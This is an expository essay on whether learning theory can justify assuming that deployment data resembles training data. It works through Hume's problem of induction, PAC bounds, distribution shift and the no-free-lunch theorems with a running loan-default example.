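# Justifying the Assumption That Deployment Data Will Resemble Training Data

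## The assumption and Hume's argument against proving it

Machine learning fits a prediction rule to recorded cases and then uses that rule on new ones. Learning theory, its mathematical branch, provides guarantees about how often such a rule will err, but these assume that the new cases come from the same unchanging source as the recorded ones. Anyone who deploys a model relies on this assumption, usually without stating it, and Hume's eighteenth-century argument implies that nobody can prove it.

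David Hume argued in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that no reasoning establishes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish it, because nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because any argument from experience already assumes the resemblance. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, where induction means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti applies the problem to much of supervised learning (learning from cases with recorded outcomes), because it generalises from past instances and requires the world to stay much as it was.

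### A lender's model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default on a two-year loan. It has records of 10,000 past borrowers that show their income, their other debts, their years in the same job, and whether they repaid. It uses these records to pick a model, a function that takes an applicant's details and returns "default" or "repay". Next year it will use the model on new applicants.

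The theory describes each group with a probability distribution. The training distribution, P, assigns a probability to every combination of details and outcome among the past borrowers. The deployment distribution, Q, does the same for the people the lender will use the model on. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The mix of applicants may change, as when more self-employed people apply. Or the mix may stay the same while the relationship between details and outcomes changes, as when interest rates rise and people who would once have repaid now default.

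To score a model, the lender needs a loss, which is a number for how bad each prediction was. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. A real lender would assign a larger loss to a missed default than to turning away a good customer, but the argument does not depend on this. A model's risk is its expected loss under a stated distribution. With 0-1 loss, that is the probability of error, so risk under P is the model's error rate over the whole source of past borrowers, and risk under Q is its error rate over the source of new ones. Its empirical risk is its average loss on a sample, here the share of the 10,000 borrowers it gets wrong. The lender can calculate the empirical risk, but it cares about the risk under Q.

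### Three strengths of "the same source"

The strongest version of the assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed probability distribution, unaffected by the others. The textbook example is repeated tosses of a coin with a known bias. If borrowers were i.i.d. draws from a known distribution P, learning that one had defaulted would not change the probability that the next one would.

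Exchangeability is weaker. A sequence is exchangeable when every reordering of the same cases has the same probability, so that order carries no information. All i.i.d. sequences are exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. Imagine that the economy is either healthy, with a 2% default rate, or sick, with a 10% rate, that each has an even chance, and that whichever it is, it stays that way for good. Each borrower then has a 6% chance of default beforehand. After one default the sick economy looks likelier, and the chance for the next borrower rises to about 8.7%. The cases are not independent, yet shuffling them changes nothing. (Every endless exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences in this way, as Bruno de Finetti proved.)

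Stationarity is a weaker assumption still, under which the joint probabilities of a sequence do not change when the whole sequence is shifted in time. An endless exchangeable sequence is always stationary, but a stationary sequence may not be exchangeable if neighbouring cases depend on each other. Suppose each month is either good or bad for repayments, the first is equally likely to be either, and every later month has a 90% chance of matching the one before. The run bad, bad, good has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while bad, good, bad has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The months are not exchangeable, because reordering them changes the probability. They are still stationary, because any pattern is as likely to begin in month one hundred as in month one. A default rate that climbs year after year would violate stationarity too.

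A stationary sequence is ergodic when averages over one long run converge, with probability 1, to their expected values. The economy that is permanently healthy or permanently sick is stationary but not ergodic, because its observed default rate will converge to either 2% or 10%, not to the expected rate of 6%.

### What ten thousand borrowers guarantee

The standard guarantee uses the i.i.d. version. Let H be the finite set of models from which the lender chooses, |H| their number, n the number of borrowers in the sample, and δ the probability of an unrepresentative sample that the lender will tolerate. If the sample consists of i.i.d. draws from P and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H satisfies

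|empirical risk − risk under P| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 models, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is ln(40,000), about 10.6, and the right-hand side is about 0.023. A model that gets 5% of the past borrowers wrong therefore has a risk under P of at most about 7.3%, unless the lender's sample was unlucky, which happens at most one time in twenty. The bound holds for all the models at once, so it also holds for whichever one the lender picks after looking at the data. Even a million models would widen the gap only to about 0.030. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the logarithm as the penalty for searching over the class.

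UMass Boston's *Learning via Uniform Convergence* gives the short proof of this two-sided form, and Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains the reasoning behind it. The proof starts with one model, fixed before looking at any data. Its losses on the 10,000 borrowers are each zero or one. If the borrowers are i.i.d. draws from P, then the losses are also i.i.d., and the expected value of each is the model's risk under P. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the average loss lies more than ε away from the risk is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The lender is searching through many models, and any of them might look good by luck, so the proof adds up the chances for all of them, which gives at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

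The i.i.d. assumption applies to the sequence of losses. Independence makes their average converge as fast as Hoeffding's inequality requires. Without independence, Seldin notes, the empirical risk may approach the true risk more slowly or never. In the healthy-or-sick economy example, it never does, because all 10,000 records come from a single state of the economy. Identical distribution makes the average an estimate of the expected loss on the next draw.

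An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) separates the roles of independence and identical distribution. The draws stay independent, but each may come from a different distribution, and the reader must prove that a similar guarantee still holds. The new guarantee concerns the average of all the past distributions. A lender whose borrowers had been drifting for five years would therefore learn a good deal about those five years combined, but would have no guarantee about the sixth.

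### The gap that more data from the past cannot close

Nothing in the bound mentions Q. To bring Q in, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and for 0-1 loss the natural one is total variation distance, written TV(P, Q): the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. A model's risk is the probability of one particular event, the event that the model errs. The probability of that event cannot differ between P and Q by more than the largest difference over all events, so

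risk under Q ≤ risk under P + TV(P, Q).

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves the same inequality for any loss between 0 and 1. A model reaches the ceiling when its errors fall exactly on the cases that are more common under Q than under P.

If one new applicant in ten belongs to a group that never appears in the records, such as people with a new kind of day-by-day contract, and the other nine are draws from P, then TV(P, Q) is 0.10. A model with a risk of 0.05 under P that misjudges every member of the new group has a risk under Q of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.145. Collecting records on a million past borrowers instead of 10,000 would shrink the sampling term from 0.023 to 0.0023 but leave TV(P, Q) at 0.10.

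Total variation gives the worst case, and the actual change in risk can be smaller. If the shift concerns something irrelevant to the model's errors, P and Q may be far apart while the risk barely changes. The lender needs only the chosen model's error rate to stay about the same, which is a weaker condition than P = Q. But this condition also concerns people who have not yet borrowed, so a sample from P cannot establish whether it holds.

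Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work through a toy model that puts a figure on how much old data is worth. In the lender's terms, the aim is to estimate the default rate among new borrowers. The lender has its 10,000 old borrowers and 200 new ones whose loans have already run their course, and it believes that the two default rates differ by at most Δ. It blends the two observed rates, giving weight α to the new one. Writing σ² for the variance of a single outcome and m for the number of new borrowers, the worst-case mean squared error is

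(1 − α)²(σ²/n + Δ²) + α²σ²/m.

Increasing the sample size n shrinks σ²/n but does not change Δ². If Δ is zero, the best choice is to pool everyone, which gives the 200 new borrowers a weight of about 2%. If Δ is two percentage points and σ² is the variance for a 5% default rate, the best weight on the new borrowers is 63%, and it would still be 63% with an unlimited number of old borrowers. The lender has to get Δ from somewhere other than the old records. In Kepplinger and Vidyashankar's full method, where outcomes for the new group are not yet available, the corresponding condition is that the new distribution lies within the stated distance. They acknowledge that this is a modelling condition, which the observed new cases alone cannot verify.

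### Hume's argument, premise by premise

The lender is asking whether anything could entitle it to treat Q as close to P. Hume returned to the general form of that question in 1748, in Section IV of his *Enquiry*, titled *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. The bread he had eaten before had nourished him, and he asks whether it follows that other bread of the same look and texture must nourish him tomorrow. He grants that everyone draws the inference and asks what reasoning could support it. The premises below condense a longer reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, each with its counterpart in the lender's case.

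1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the uniformity principle, the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The lender relies on it when it expects heavily indebted applicants to default because heavily indebted borrowers did so before.
2. An argument for the uniformity principle must be either demonstrative, proceeding by reason alone, or probable, proceeding from experience. The lender can turn to mathematics or to its records, and there is no third place to look.
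3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. The finite-class bound has this standing. Anyone who accepts that the data are i.i.d. and rejects the bound has made a mistake in mathematics.
4. Denying the uniformity principle involves no contradiction. Next year's applicants could have the same incomes, debts and jobs as last year's and default three times as often. That would be a disaster for the lender, but the description is perfectly consistent.
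5. Every probable argument presupposes the uniformity principle. If the lender reasons that borrowers have behaved steadily for five years and so will behave steadily in the sixth, it has already assumed that the sixth year is like the other five.
6. No argument can support a principle that it presupposes. Five steady years give no reason to expect P and Q to match to anybody who does not already expect the future to follow the past.

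The third and fourth premises rule out a proof by logic, and the fifth and sixth rule out support from experience. Hume says that arguing for the uniformity principle from experience is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". If the list of options is complete, no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the old borrowers to the new ones.

A natural reply is that this demands too much. The lender only wants to know that its model will probably do well, and learning theory deals in probabilities. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), recommends the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the framework to which the finite-class bound belongs, to anyone interested in induction. He has a point, because the bound answers a question Hume himself asked: what process of reasoning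 could draw from a hundred instances a conclusion that it does not draw from one, when the hundred are no different from the one? For a single model with δ = 0.05, one borrower gives a margin of 1.36, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A hundred borrowers give a margin of 0.14.

But the proof shows only that the empirical risk is probably a good guide if the cases are i.i.d. draws from P and the next case is another draw from P. This condition contains the uniformity principle in a mathematical and rather demanding form. Because the theorem assumes the principle, it answers a question about sample size but not Hume's question of how to justify the principle.

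Kim and Kang (2026) formalize this observation in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*. They count a machine as having learned a probability only if it can derive, from mathematics and the record of its data, that its estimates converge on the truth. No finite record implies that data are i.i.d., so the derivation can include that assumption only as an axiom. They then prove that a PAC guarantee is circular when the machine is meant to learn the true probability, because assuming that the cases are identically distributed already means assuming that they share one true probability.

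Kim and Kang's standard is severe, and a lender satisfied with a conditional guarantee can accept the theorem and keep lending. Their example of a case that meets the standard is more telling. It is the probability of a sentence within a finite corpus of everything people have already said or written, and they state that the result does not cover sentences outside the corpus. The lender's equivalent would be the default rate among loans that have already closed. The lender can calculate that rate exactly without assuming anything about the future, but the rate alone does not predict defaults on new loans.

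Exchangeability or stationarity would be easier to believe of borrowers than i.i.d., and theorists have proved guarantees under various weaker conditions, but each is still an assumption about cases that nobody has seen. Steve Hanneke, in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), observes that learning theorists have generally met scepticism by adding assumptions under which learning works. He drops independence and stationarity but still assumes that learning is possible, which may be the least one can assume.

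### Why a held-out test set does not help

Most practitioners would justify their trust in a model by its score on a test set, which consists of cases set aside at the start and kept out of training. The lender might train on 8,000 of its borrowers and test on the other 2,000. A model chosen because it fits certain data will look better on those data than it is, and testing on fresh data removes this bias. Seldin gives the extreme case of a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar past case. Its error on its own training data is zero, since each case is most similar to itself, but its error on fresh cases is usually higher. With 2,000 test borrowers and one finished model, the test error lies within about 0.030 of the risk under P, at 95% confidence.

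The test on the 2,000 borrowers still estimates the risk under P, because they come from the same past as the 8,000. The lender wanted to justify the inference from those borrowers to next year's applicants. Hume answered an argument of the same form in the *Treatise*. Suppose someone says that past meals have revealed bread's hidden power to nourish. Hume replies that the past meals show at most that those pieces of bread had the power at that time, not that the power persists or that similar-looking bread shares it. Likewise, a good test score is evidence that the model suited those borrowers at that time.

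The lender can do better by splitting its records by date, training on the first three years and testing on the last two. Seldin recommends keeping the time order to get an idea of how much things vary over time, and failure on this test is a useful warning. If the model passes, it has worked across one change of period, but to conclude that it will work across the next, the lender must assume that the coming change resembles the earlier one. The lender could reply that its dated tests have been reliable guides before, but that is also a fact about the past, so the same question applies. Hume saw that this exchange can go on "in infinitum".

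Hume did not want people to stop relying on experience. He answered the objection that his own conduct refuted his doubts by saying, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point"; it was as a philosopher that he wanted to see the foundation. He thought that custom, not reasoning, carries the mind from past to future. Scholars disagree about whether he also thought such inferences were unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Don Garrett and David Owen the reading that he was making a psychological claim about what produces these inferences, and that he never added the premise that an inference without reasoning behind it is unjustified. The sceptical reading took a long time to become standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume rarely used the word "induction", and almost nobody before the twentieth century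 thought that he had raised a sceptical problem about it. This historical question matters little to the lender, because the argument is equally strong whoever first intended it.

### Five positions

Philosophers, statisticians and learning theorists have developed five positions on what could justify the assumption. On the sceptical view, every justification is circular, and the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learning method beats another across all possible worlds, express the same difficulty mathematically. The local view, which Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald describe in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), is that each inference rests on its own specific assumption about its subject, such as how this loan market works, so there is no universal uniformity principle to justify. On the Bayesian view, stability is part of what a person believes before the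 data arrive, and the person then uses the rules of probability to revise those beliefs in light of the data. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) reports that some historians think Thomas Bayes wrote his founding essay as a reply to Hume. Defenders of the optimality view argue that a forecaster can do nearly as well as the best available method whatever outcomes occur, and they do not try to show that the world is stable. On the invariance view, P and Q will differ, but some relations, typically causal ones, hold in both. A model that uses only those relations can still work after the change, though a lender whose own decisions alter who borrows and who repays may disturb even them.

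## The sceptical view that every justification is circular

Sceptics accept Hume's argument in full. They hold that nobody has a good reason to expect Q to resemble P, and that anyone who offers one has already assumed the conclusion. Since the 1990s they have also been able to draw on mathematics, beginning with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in that decade. Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalisation.

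### Eight histories of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce the theorems with an example about oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, a person predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories over the three days. A prediction rule must give a guess for each of the seven situations the person could face before a bowl (one on the first day, two on the second and four on the third), so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible rules.

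The table shows two of them. Both guess "tasty" on the first day. After that, one always guesses that the bowl will be like yesterday's, and the other always guesses that it will be the opposite.

| History | Errors, "same as yesterday" | Errors, "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

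Both rules have an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, and so do the other 126. This is because a rule and a pattern of right and wrong guesses together determine the history. If the pattern is right, wrong, right, the first bowl must match the rule's first guess. The first bowl determines the rule's second guess, and since that guess was wrong, the second bowl must be the opposite. The third bowl is determined in the same way. For every rule, each of the eight possible patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history. If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half, the same as guessing at random.

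The original theorems concern classification. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into eight types by three yes-or-no questions, and each type either always repays or always defaults. The lender has seen six of the types. The other two could behave in four ways, and any model the lender picks will be right about both types in one of these, about one type in two, and about neither in one. In general, let f be the true assignment of outcomes to inputs, m the number of training cases, and C the loss on inputs that did not appear in training. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states that for a broad range of losses, the sum over all assignments

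Σ_f P(C | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. An algorithm that does well on some assignments must do correspondingly badly on the others.

The result also covers methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, an analyst holds out part of the data and keeps whichever algorithm makes the fewest errors on it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm that makes the most. Averaged over all assignments, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and that it is difficult even to construct a case where it wins. But he thinks the preference for cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that is very hard to express mathematically and that nobody debates.

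None of this contradicts the finite-class bound, which limits the gap between a model's error rate on past borrowers and its risk under P but allows both to be high. If every borrower's outcome were a coin toss, the best of the lender's 1,000 models might get 48% of the past borrowers wrong, and its risk under P would be 50%. The gap of 0.02 is within the bound's margin of 0.023.

### Learning which learners to trust

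Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that decades of experience with which learning methods work can't resolve the problem, because relying on that experience assumes that methods that worked in the past will keep working.

They begin with a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. A learner observes that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would say that 0 gives 0, because they assume that the function returns its input. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives 9 for 0. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, and 19¹⁵ of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0. To prefer one answer, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to favour one generalisation over others that fit the data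 equally well. The uniformity principle does not supply one, since both functions continue a pattern in the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s. As *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts his argument, someone has to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past, and induction cannot certify that choice.

The same counting argument applies when each input is a whole learning problem and each output is the function that solves it. The problems a learner has already solved are its training cases, and the next problem is an unseen input. However many problems the learner has solved, each possible solution to the next one appears in equally many of the mappings from problems to solutions that fit its record. Past success with simple functions is therefore no reason to expect a simple function to work next time, unless the learner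 already has a bias about how one problem relates to another.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function of the same sort, and it survives a day only if its function returns that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors handle those three correctly. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, eighteen in every nineteen survivors will die when they meet a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first day, so selection has not made the population any better at handling new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner must start with some bias that does not come from data, and they propose one that favours short programs.

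### What equal weights assume

The obvious objection is that the seemingly neutral choice to treat the eight histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that each bowl is an independent toss of a fair coin. Under that assumption, two tasty bowls give no evidence about the third, so there is nothing to learn and all learning methods do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues that describes equal weighting as defining "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

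The weighting also makes the theorems awkward to use against the assumption that P equals Q. It treats the data as repeated tosses of one fair coin, which are i.i.d., so all prediction rules tie in a world where the future comes from exactly the same source as the past. The tie shows that learning requires the source to contain some pattern as well as be stable, but it does not show that sources are unstable.

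Wolpert denies that he assumes a random universe. He describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, and he points out that it is not enough to say that the real world is non-uniform, since this does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. One would have to say in which way it is non-uniform. He is right about that. He also offers a further theorem, which averages over all possible weightings of the assignments, and in which every algorithm again wins as much as it loses. But an even average over all weightings gives each oatmeal history an overall probability of one eighth, by symmetry, so the fair coin has come back. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the move inconclusive for this sort of reason, and think that Wolpert owes a justification for the equal weights. (Wolpert's 2021 paper is a response to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, and Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to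 the no free lunch theorem*, replies that his own defence of induction is not tied to any particular weighting.)

A separate objection is that some versions of the theorem assume cases are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which is not true of real data. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) answers this objection with a version for uneven distributions, but that version does not address the weighting of worlds.

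A weaker theorem needs no weights. For any learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the oatmeal example, the proof is to serve, each day, the bowl that the rule did not predict. The rule is then always wrong, while another rule that happens to predict that sequence of bowls is always right. *Understanding Machine Learning* contains a version for classification with two outcomes. If an algorithm sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a distribution under which its expected risk is at least a quarter, although another algorithm would have a risk of zero. The meta version can be weakened in the same way. For any method of learning from past problems, there is a sequence of problems on which it does badly and some other method does well.

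This shows that no data-only algorithm works everywhere, and so that every one of them has an inductive bias, but it does not establish scepticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the theorems correspond to the half of Hume's argument that rules out a proof by logic alone. A sceptic also has to show that no appeal to experience could help, and Hume's reason was that any such appeal would be circular.

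### Kim and Kang's charge of circularity

Kim and Kang claim to prove that the i.i.d. assumption leads to this kind of circularity. In what they call a proper derivation, every premise is an axiom, a mathematical definition, a recorded observation, or something that follows from these. A mere derivation is also valid, but one of its premises is a global assumption about the data that does not follow from the record. If 500 of the lender's 10,000 past borrowers defaulted, the lender can properly derive that 5% did. It has only a mere derivation of the claim that its model's risk under P is probably below 7.3%, because that derivation assumes that borrowers are i.i.d.

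They call a derivation circular when it is meant to establish that a machine has learned something and one of its premises is a global claim about that same thing. Their Theorem 5 is that the PAC guarantee becomes circular when the machine is supposed to learn a true probability. In the lender's case, suppose the true probability of default is 2% in some months and 10% in others. The lender sees only who defaults, not this probability, and people default in both kinds of month. The machine labels each month "2%" or "10%", and its error is the probability that a label is wrong. The proof then has three steps.

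1. If the monthly probabilities are i.i.d., the correct labelling is PAC learnable.
2. If the labelling is PAC learnable, the machine can compute its own error.
3. To compute its error, the machine must know which months really are 2% months. Only the assumption that the months are identically distributed can tell it this, and that was the assumption in step 1.

Step 2 is wrong. *Understanding Machine Learning* defines a class of models as PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough i.i.d. examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a model whose true error is at most ε. The definition does not require the learner to compute that error, and the book states that the learner does not know the distribution on which the error depends. The lender can still compute a bound on the error, because the bound contains only the number of models, the number of borrowers and the tolerated chance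 of a bad sample, all of which the lender knows. This contradicts Kim and Kang's additional claim that a machine that cannot compute the error cannot compute a bound on it either.

Step 3 also has a problem, because Kim and Kang take identical distribution to mean that all the months share one true probability. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each month whether the probability is 2% or 10%. The months are then i.i.d., but they can have different probabilities. The i.i.d. assumption fixes how often each probability occurs, but not in which months.

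A premise can be unsupported without being circular. An argument is circular if it assumes what it sets out to show. In making the i.i.d. assumption, the lender assumes that its borrowers come from a fixed source, but not how often they default or how often the model errs. It gets those figures from its records, and different records would have produced different figures. Kim and Kang anticipate this reply, saying that the record enters into the estimate but not into its justification, since the bound holds whatever the data turn out to be. That is true of the general theorem, but the lender's conclusion that its risk is probably below 7.3% depends on both the theorem and the 5% error rate in the records. The lender would be arguing in a circle if it used the guarantee to argue that its source of borrowers is stable, which is the case Hume had in mind.

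For a sceptic the distinction may not matter much, because a conclusion that depends on an unsupported premise is not justified either. Kim and Kang do establish that the guarantee is a mere derivation. How much this matters depends on whether one accepts that only proper derivations justify anything. That standard demands a deduction from what people have already observed, and Hume said that no such deduction is available for claims about the unobserved. There is no reason to accept the standard if one thinks that experience can support a conclusion without logically implying it.

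Kim and Kang's one positive case, the finite corpus, covers only recorded sentences. The machine divides the number of times each sentence occurs by the total, so any sentence outside the corpus gets a probability of zero, however large the corpus is. Kim and Kang admit that this cannot be right for a language in which people constantly say new things, and they list the probability of an unseen sentence as an open problem.

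Kim and Kang nevertheless offer the finite corpus as a clue to why language models succeed. The clue is weak because, as they note, language models also process sentences that never occurred in any corpus. They argue that a machine can approximate a probability only where an ideal machine could learn it exactly. But by "approximate" they mean that the machine can prove how close it is, and they allow that a machine may come close without such a proof. Their theorems are therefore consistent with a model handling new sentences well without any proof that it will.

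### Whether a changing world defeats machines

Hume argued that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that it will not where human beings are involved. They regard people and their surroundings as complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium. They say that such systems are non-ergodic, so Q never equals P. A low error on past data therefore, in their view, "provides no guarantee as to future performance", and they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

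Non-ergodicity, the failure of long-run averages to settle at their expected values, is the wrong property for this argument. The economy that is permanently healthy or permanently sick is non-ergodic, but a lender in the healthy economy will keep seeing the 2% default rate it has seen so far, so its records are an excellent guide. The economy in which each month has a 90% chance of matching the month before is ergodic, but if a lender trains on a long mixture of good and bad months, the month after a bad one will be quite unlike its training data.

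Landgrebe and Smith's example has the same difficulty. They borrow from the physicist Ole Peters a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting wealth, while a typical player has about half of one per cent left. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, as they say, but the multipliers are i.i.d., so all of learning theory's guarantees would apply to a machine that had to learn how often each multiplier comes up.

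A process whose probabilities change over time would make Q differ from P. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems also have such changing probabilities, and they are surely right that some change is always under way in lending, language and much else. But even if P and Q are never exactly equal, it does not follow that they differ by much. If the total variation distance between them is 0.01, a model's error rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

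A lender without a guarantee from learning theory may still make good predictions for years. Landgrebe and Smith similarly say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If brains manage this without such a guarantee, the lack of one cannot be what stops machines. The argument must then depend on their other premise, that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system, and that premise would need its own evidence.

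Landgrebe and Smith discuss evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and had found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it first appeared. That benchmark includes code that is not public, but its tasks are also longer and harder. Leaked test questions are a problem because a score on cases that the model has already seen does not even estimate its risk under P. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a faulty benchmark does not show that an ability is missing, and that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores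 on tests designed to prevent leaks.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail tests that use fresh, withheld material, because they think machines cannot handle sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that were missing from their training data. As of late 2026, this is false. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and a proof that nobody had found cannot have been in the training data.

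Mathematics is a favourable case because its rules do not drift and, as Kim and Kang point out, a program such as Lean can check a language model's proofs. A proof that passes is correct whether or not the problem resembled anything in training. These results refute the prediction about unseen sequences, but they are much weaker evidence about how a model will cope when the relationship between inputs and outcomes is changing. A sceptic can also accept all of them and still ask what they imply about the next problem, since they too are past cases. The lender has no equivalent of Lean. It finds out whether a forecast was right up to two years later, and by then it is lending to different people.

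## The local view that each use rests on its own facts

People at the lender would defend its model by saying that the approval rules have not changed, that most people who default have lost a job, and that an earlier model held up in the last recession. On the local view, this is the right sort of defence, and it does not need a more general principle behind it, such as the uniformity of nature, which nobody at the lender would cite anyway.

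### Some assumption for every inference

Hume's argument begins with the premise that every inductive inference relies on the uniformity principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume reached this premise by a fallacy that logicians call a quantifier shift. Every inductive inference needs some assumption about the world, but this doesn't imply that they all need the same one, just as the fact that every loan has a borrower doesn't imply that one borrower took out all the loans.

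Even if we joined all the separate assumptions into one long conjunction and called it the uniformity principle, each inference would still depend only on its own part. Suppose the lender assumes that job loss causes most defaults, based on interviews with people who missed payments. To trust the interviews, it has to assume that people describe their finances honestly. That is a different assumption from the one the interviews support, so the lender's reasoning is not circular.

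A single principle also probably could not justify all inductive inferences, because we would still face Goodman's problem of choosing the respects in which the future will resemble the past. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having been under 40 on every birthday so far gives someone no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

Samir Okasha extended Sober's point from assumptions to rules. If everyone used one fixed rule to turn data into beliefs, the reliability of that rule would be a universal assumption. Okasha denies that there is such a rule. He thinks people should revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, but he points out that the beliefs they reach depend on what they believed beforehand as well as on the data. Leah Henderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, finds this problematic because all such inferences still share the rule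 for revising beliefs.

### Bismuth and wax

John Norton based a theory of induction on the local view. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is secure. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

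Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He holds that every good induction is licensed by a fact of this kind, which applies only in its own domain. The inference is still inductive even with the licensing fact stated, because the fact holds only generally. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, and a chemist who generalises from a few samples of bismuth takes the risk that bismuth is another such element.

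The contrast between bismuth and wax could also arise in the lender's data. Suppose that 1% of past borrowers whose employers deducted repayments from their wages defaulted, and so did 1% of those who had answered a certain radio advertisement. The licensing fact for the wage figure is that the lender gets its money before the borrower does for as long as the job lasts. The people who answered the advertisement were just whoever happened to be listening, and the lender knows of nothing that would make next year's listeners similar.

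Norton thinks his theory also explains how people make inferences safer. People can do little about the risk of an inference when it lies in the rule of arguing from "some" to "all", because nobody can say how reliable that rule is in general. But if the risk lies in a fact, they can investigate it. The lender, for example, can find out how often borrowers with wage deductions leave their jobs. Chemists likewise became much better at generalising from single samples once they learned which substances were elements, although the form of their arguments did not change.

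### Why cross-validation beats its opposite

The no-free-lunch theorems concern algorithms that take in only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms also need a class of candidates to choose from, such as the lender's H with its 1,000 models. By choosing this class, the lender makes the local assumption that at least one member has a low enough risk to be useful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the resulting justification "model-relative" because they use the word "model" for the whole class.

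Empirical risk minimisation picks the member of H with the fewest errors on the sample. If the borrowers are i.i.d. draws from P, its expected risk exceeds the risk of the best member by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)), which is about 0.019 for the lender. By the same argument, a method that picks the member with the most errors has an expected risk within 0.019 of the worst member's. Anyone who considers the two methods equally justified would have to be indifferent between the best and worst members of H.

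The same reasoning applies to cross-validation, which Wolpert put on a level with anti-cross-validation. In a simple version, the lender trains m different algorithms on half of its n records and keeps the result that makes the fewest errors on the other half. Let R_k be the expected risk of algorithm k after training on the first half. The expected risk of the model that the lender keeps is then at most

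min_k R_k + √(ln m / n).

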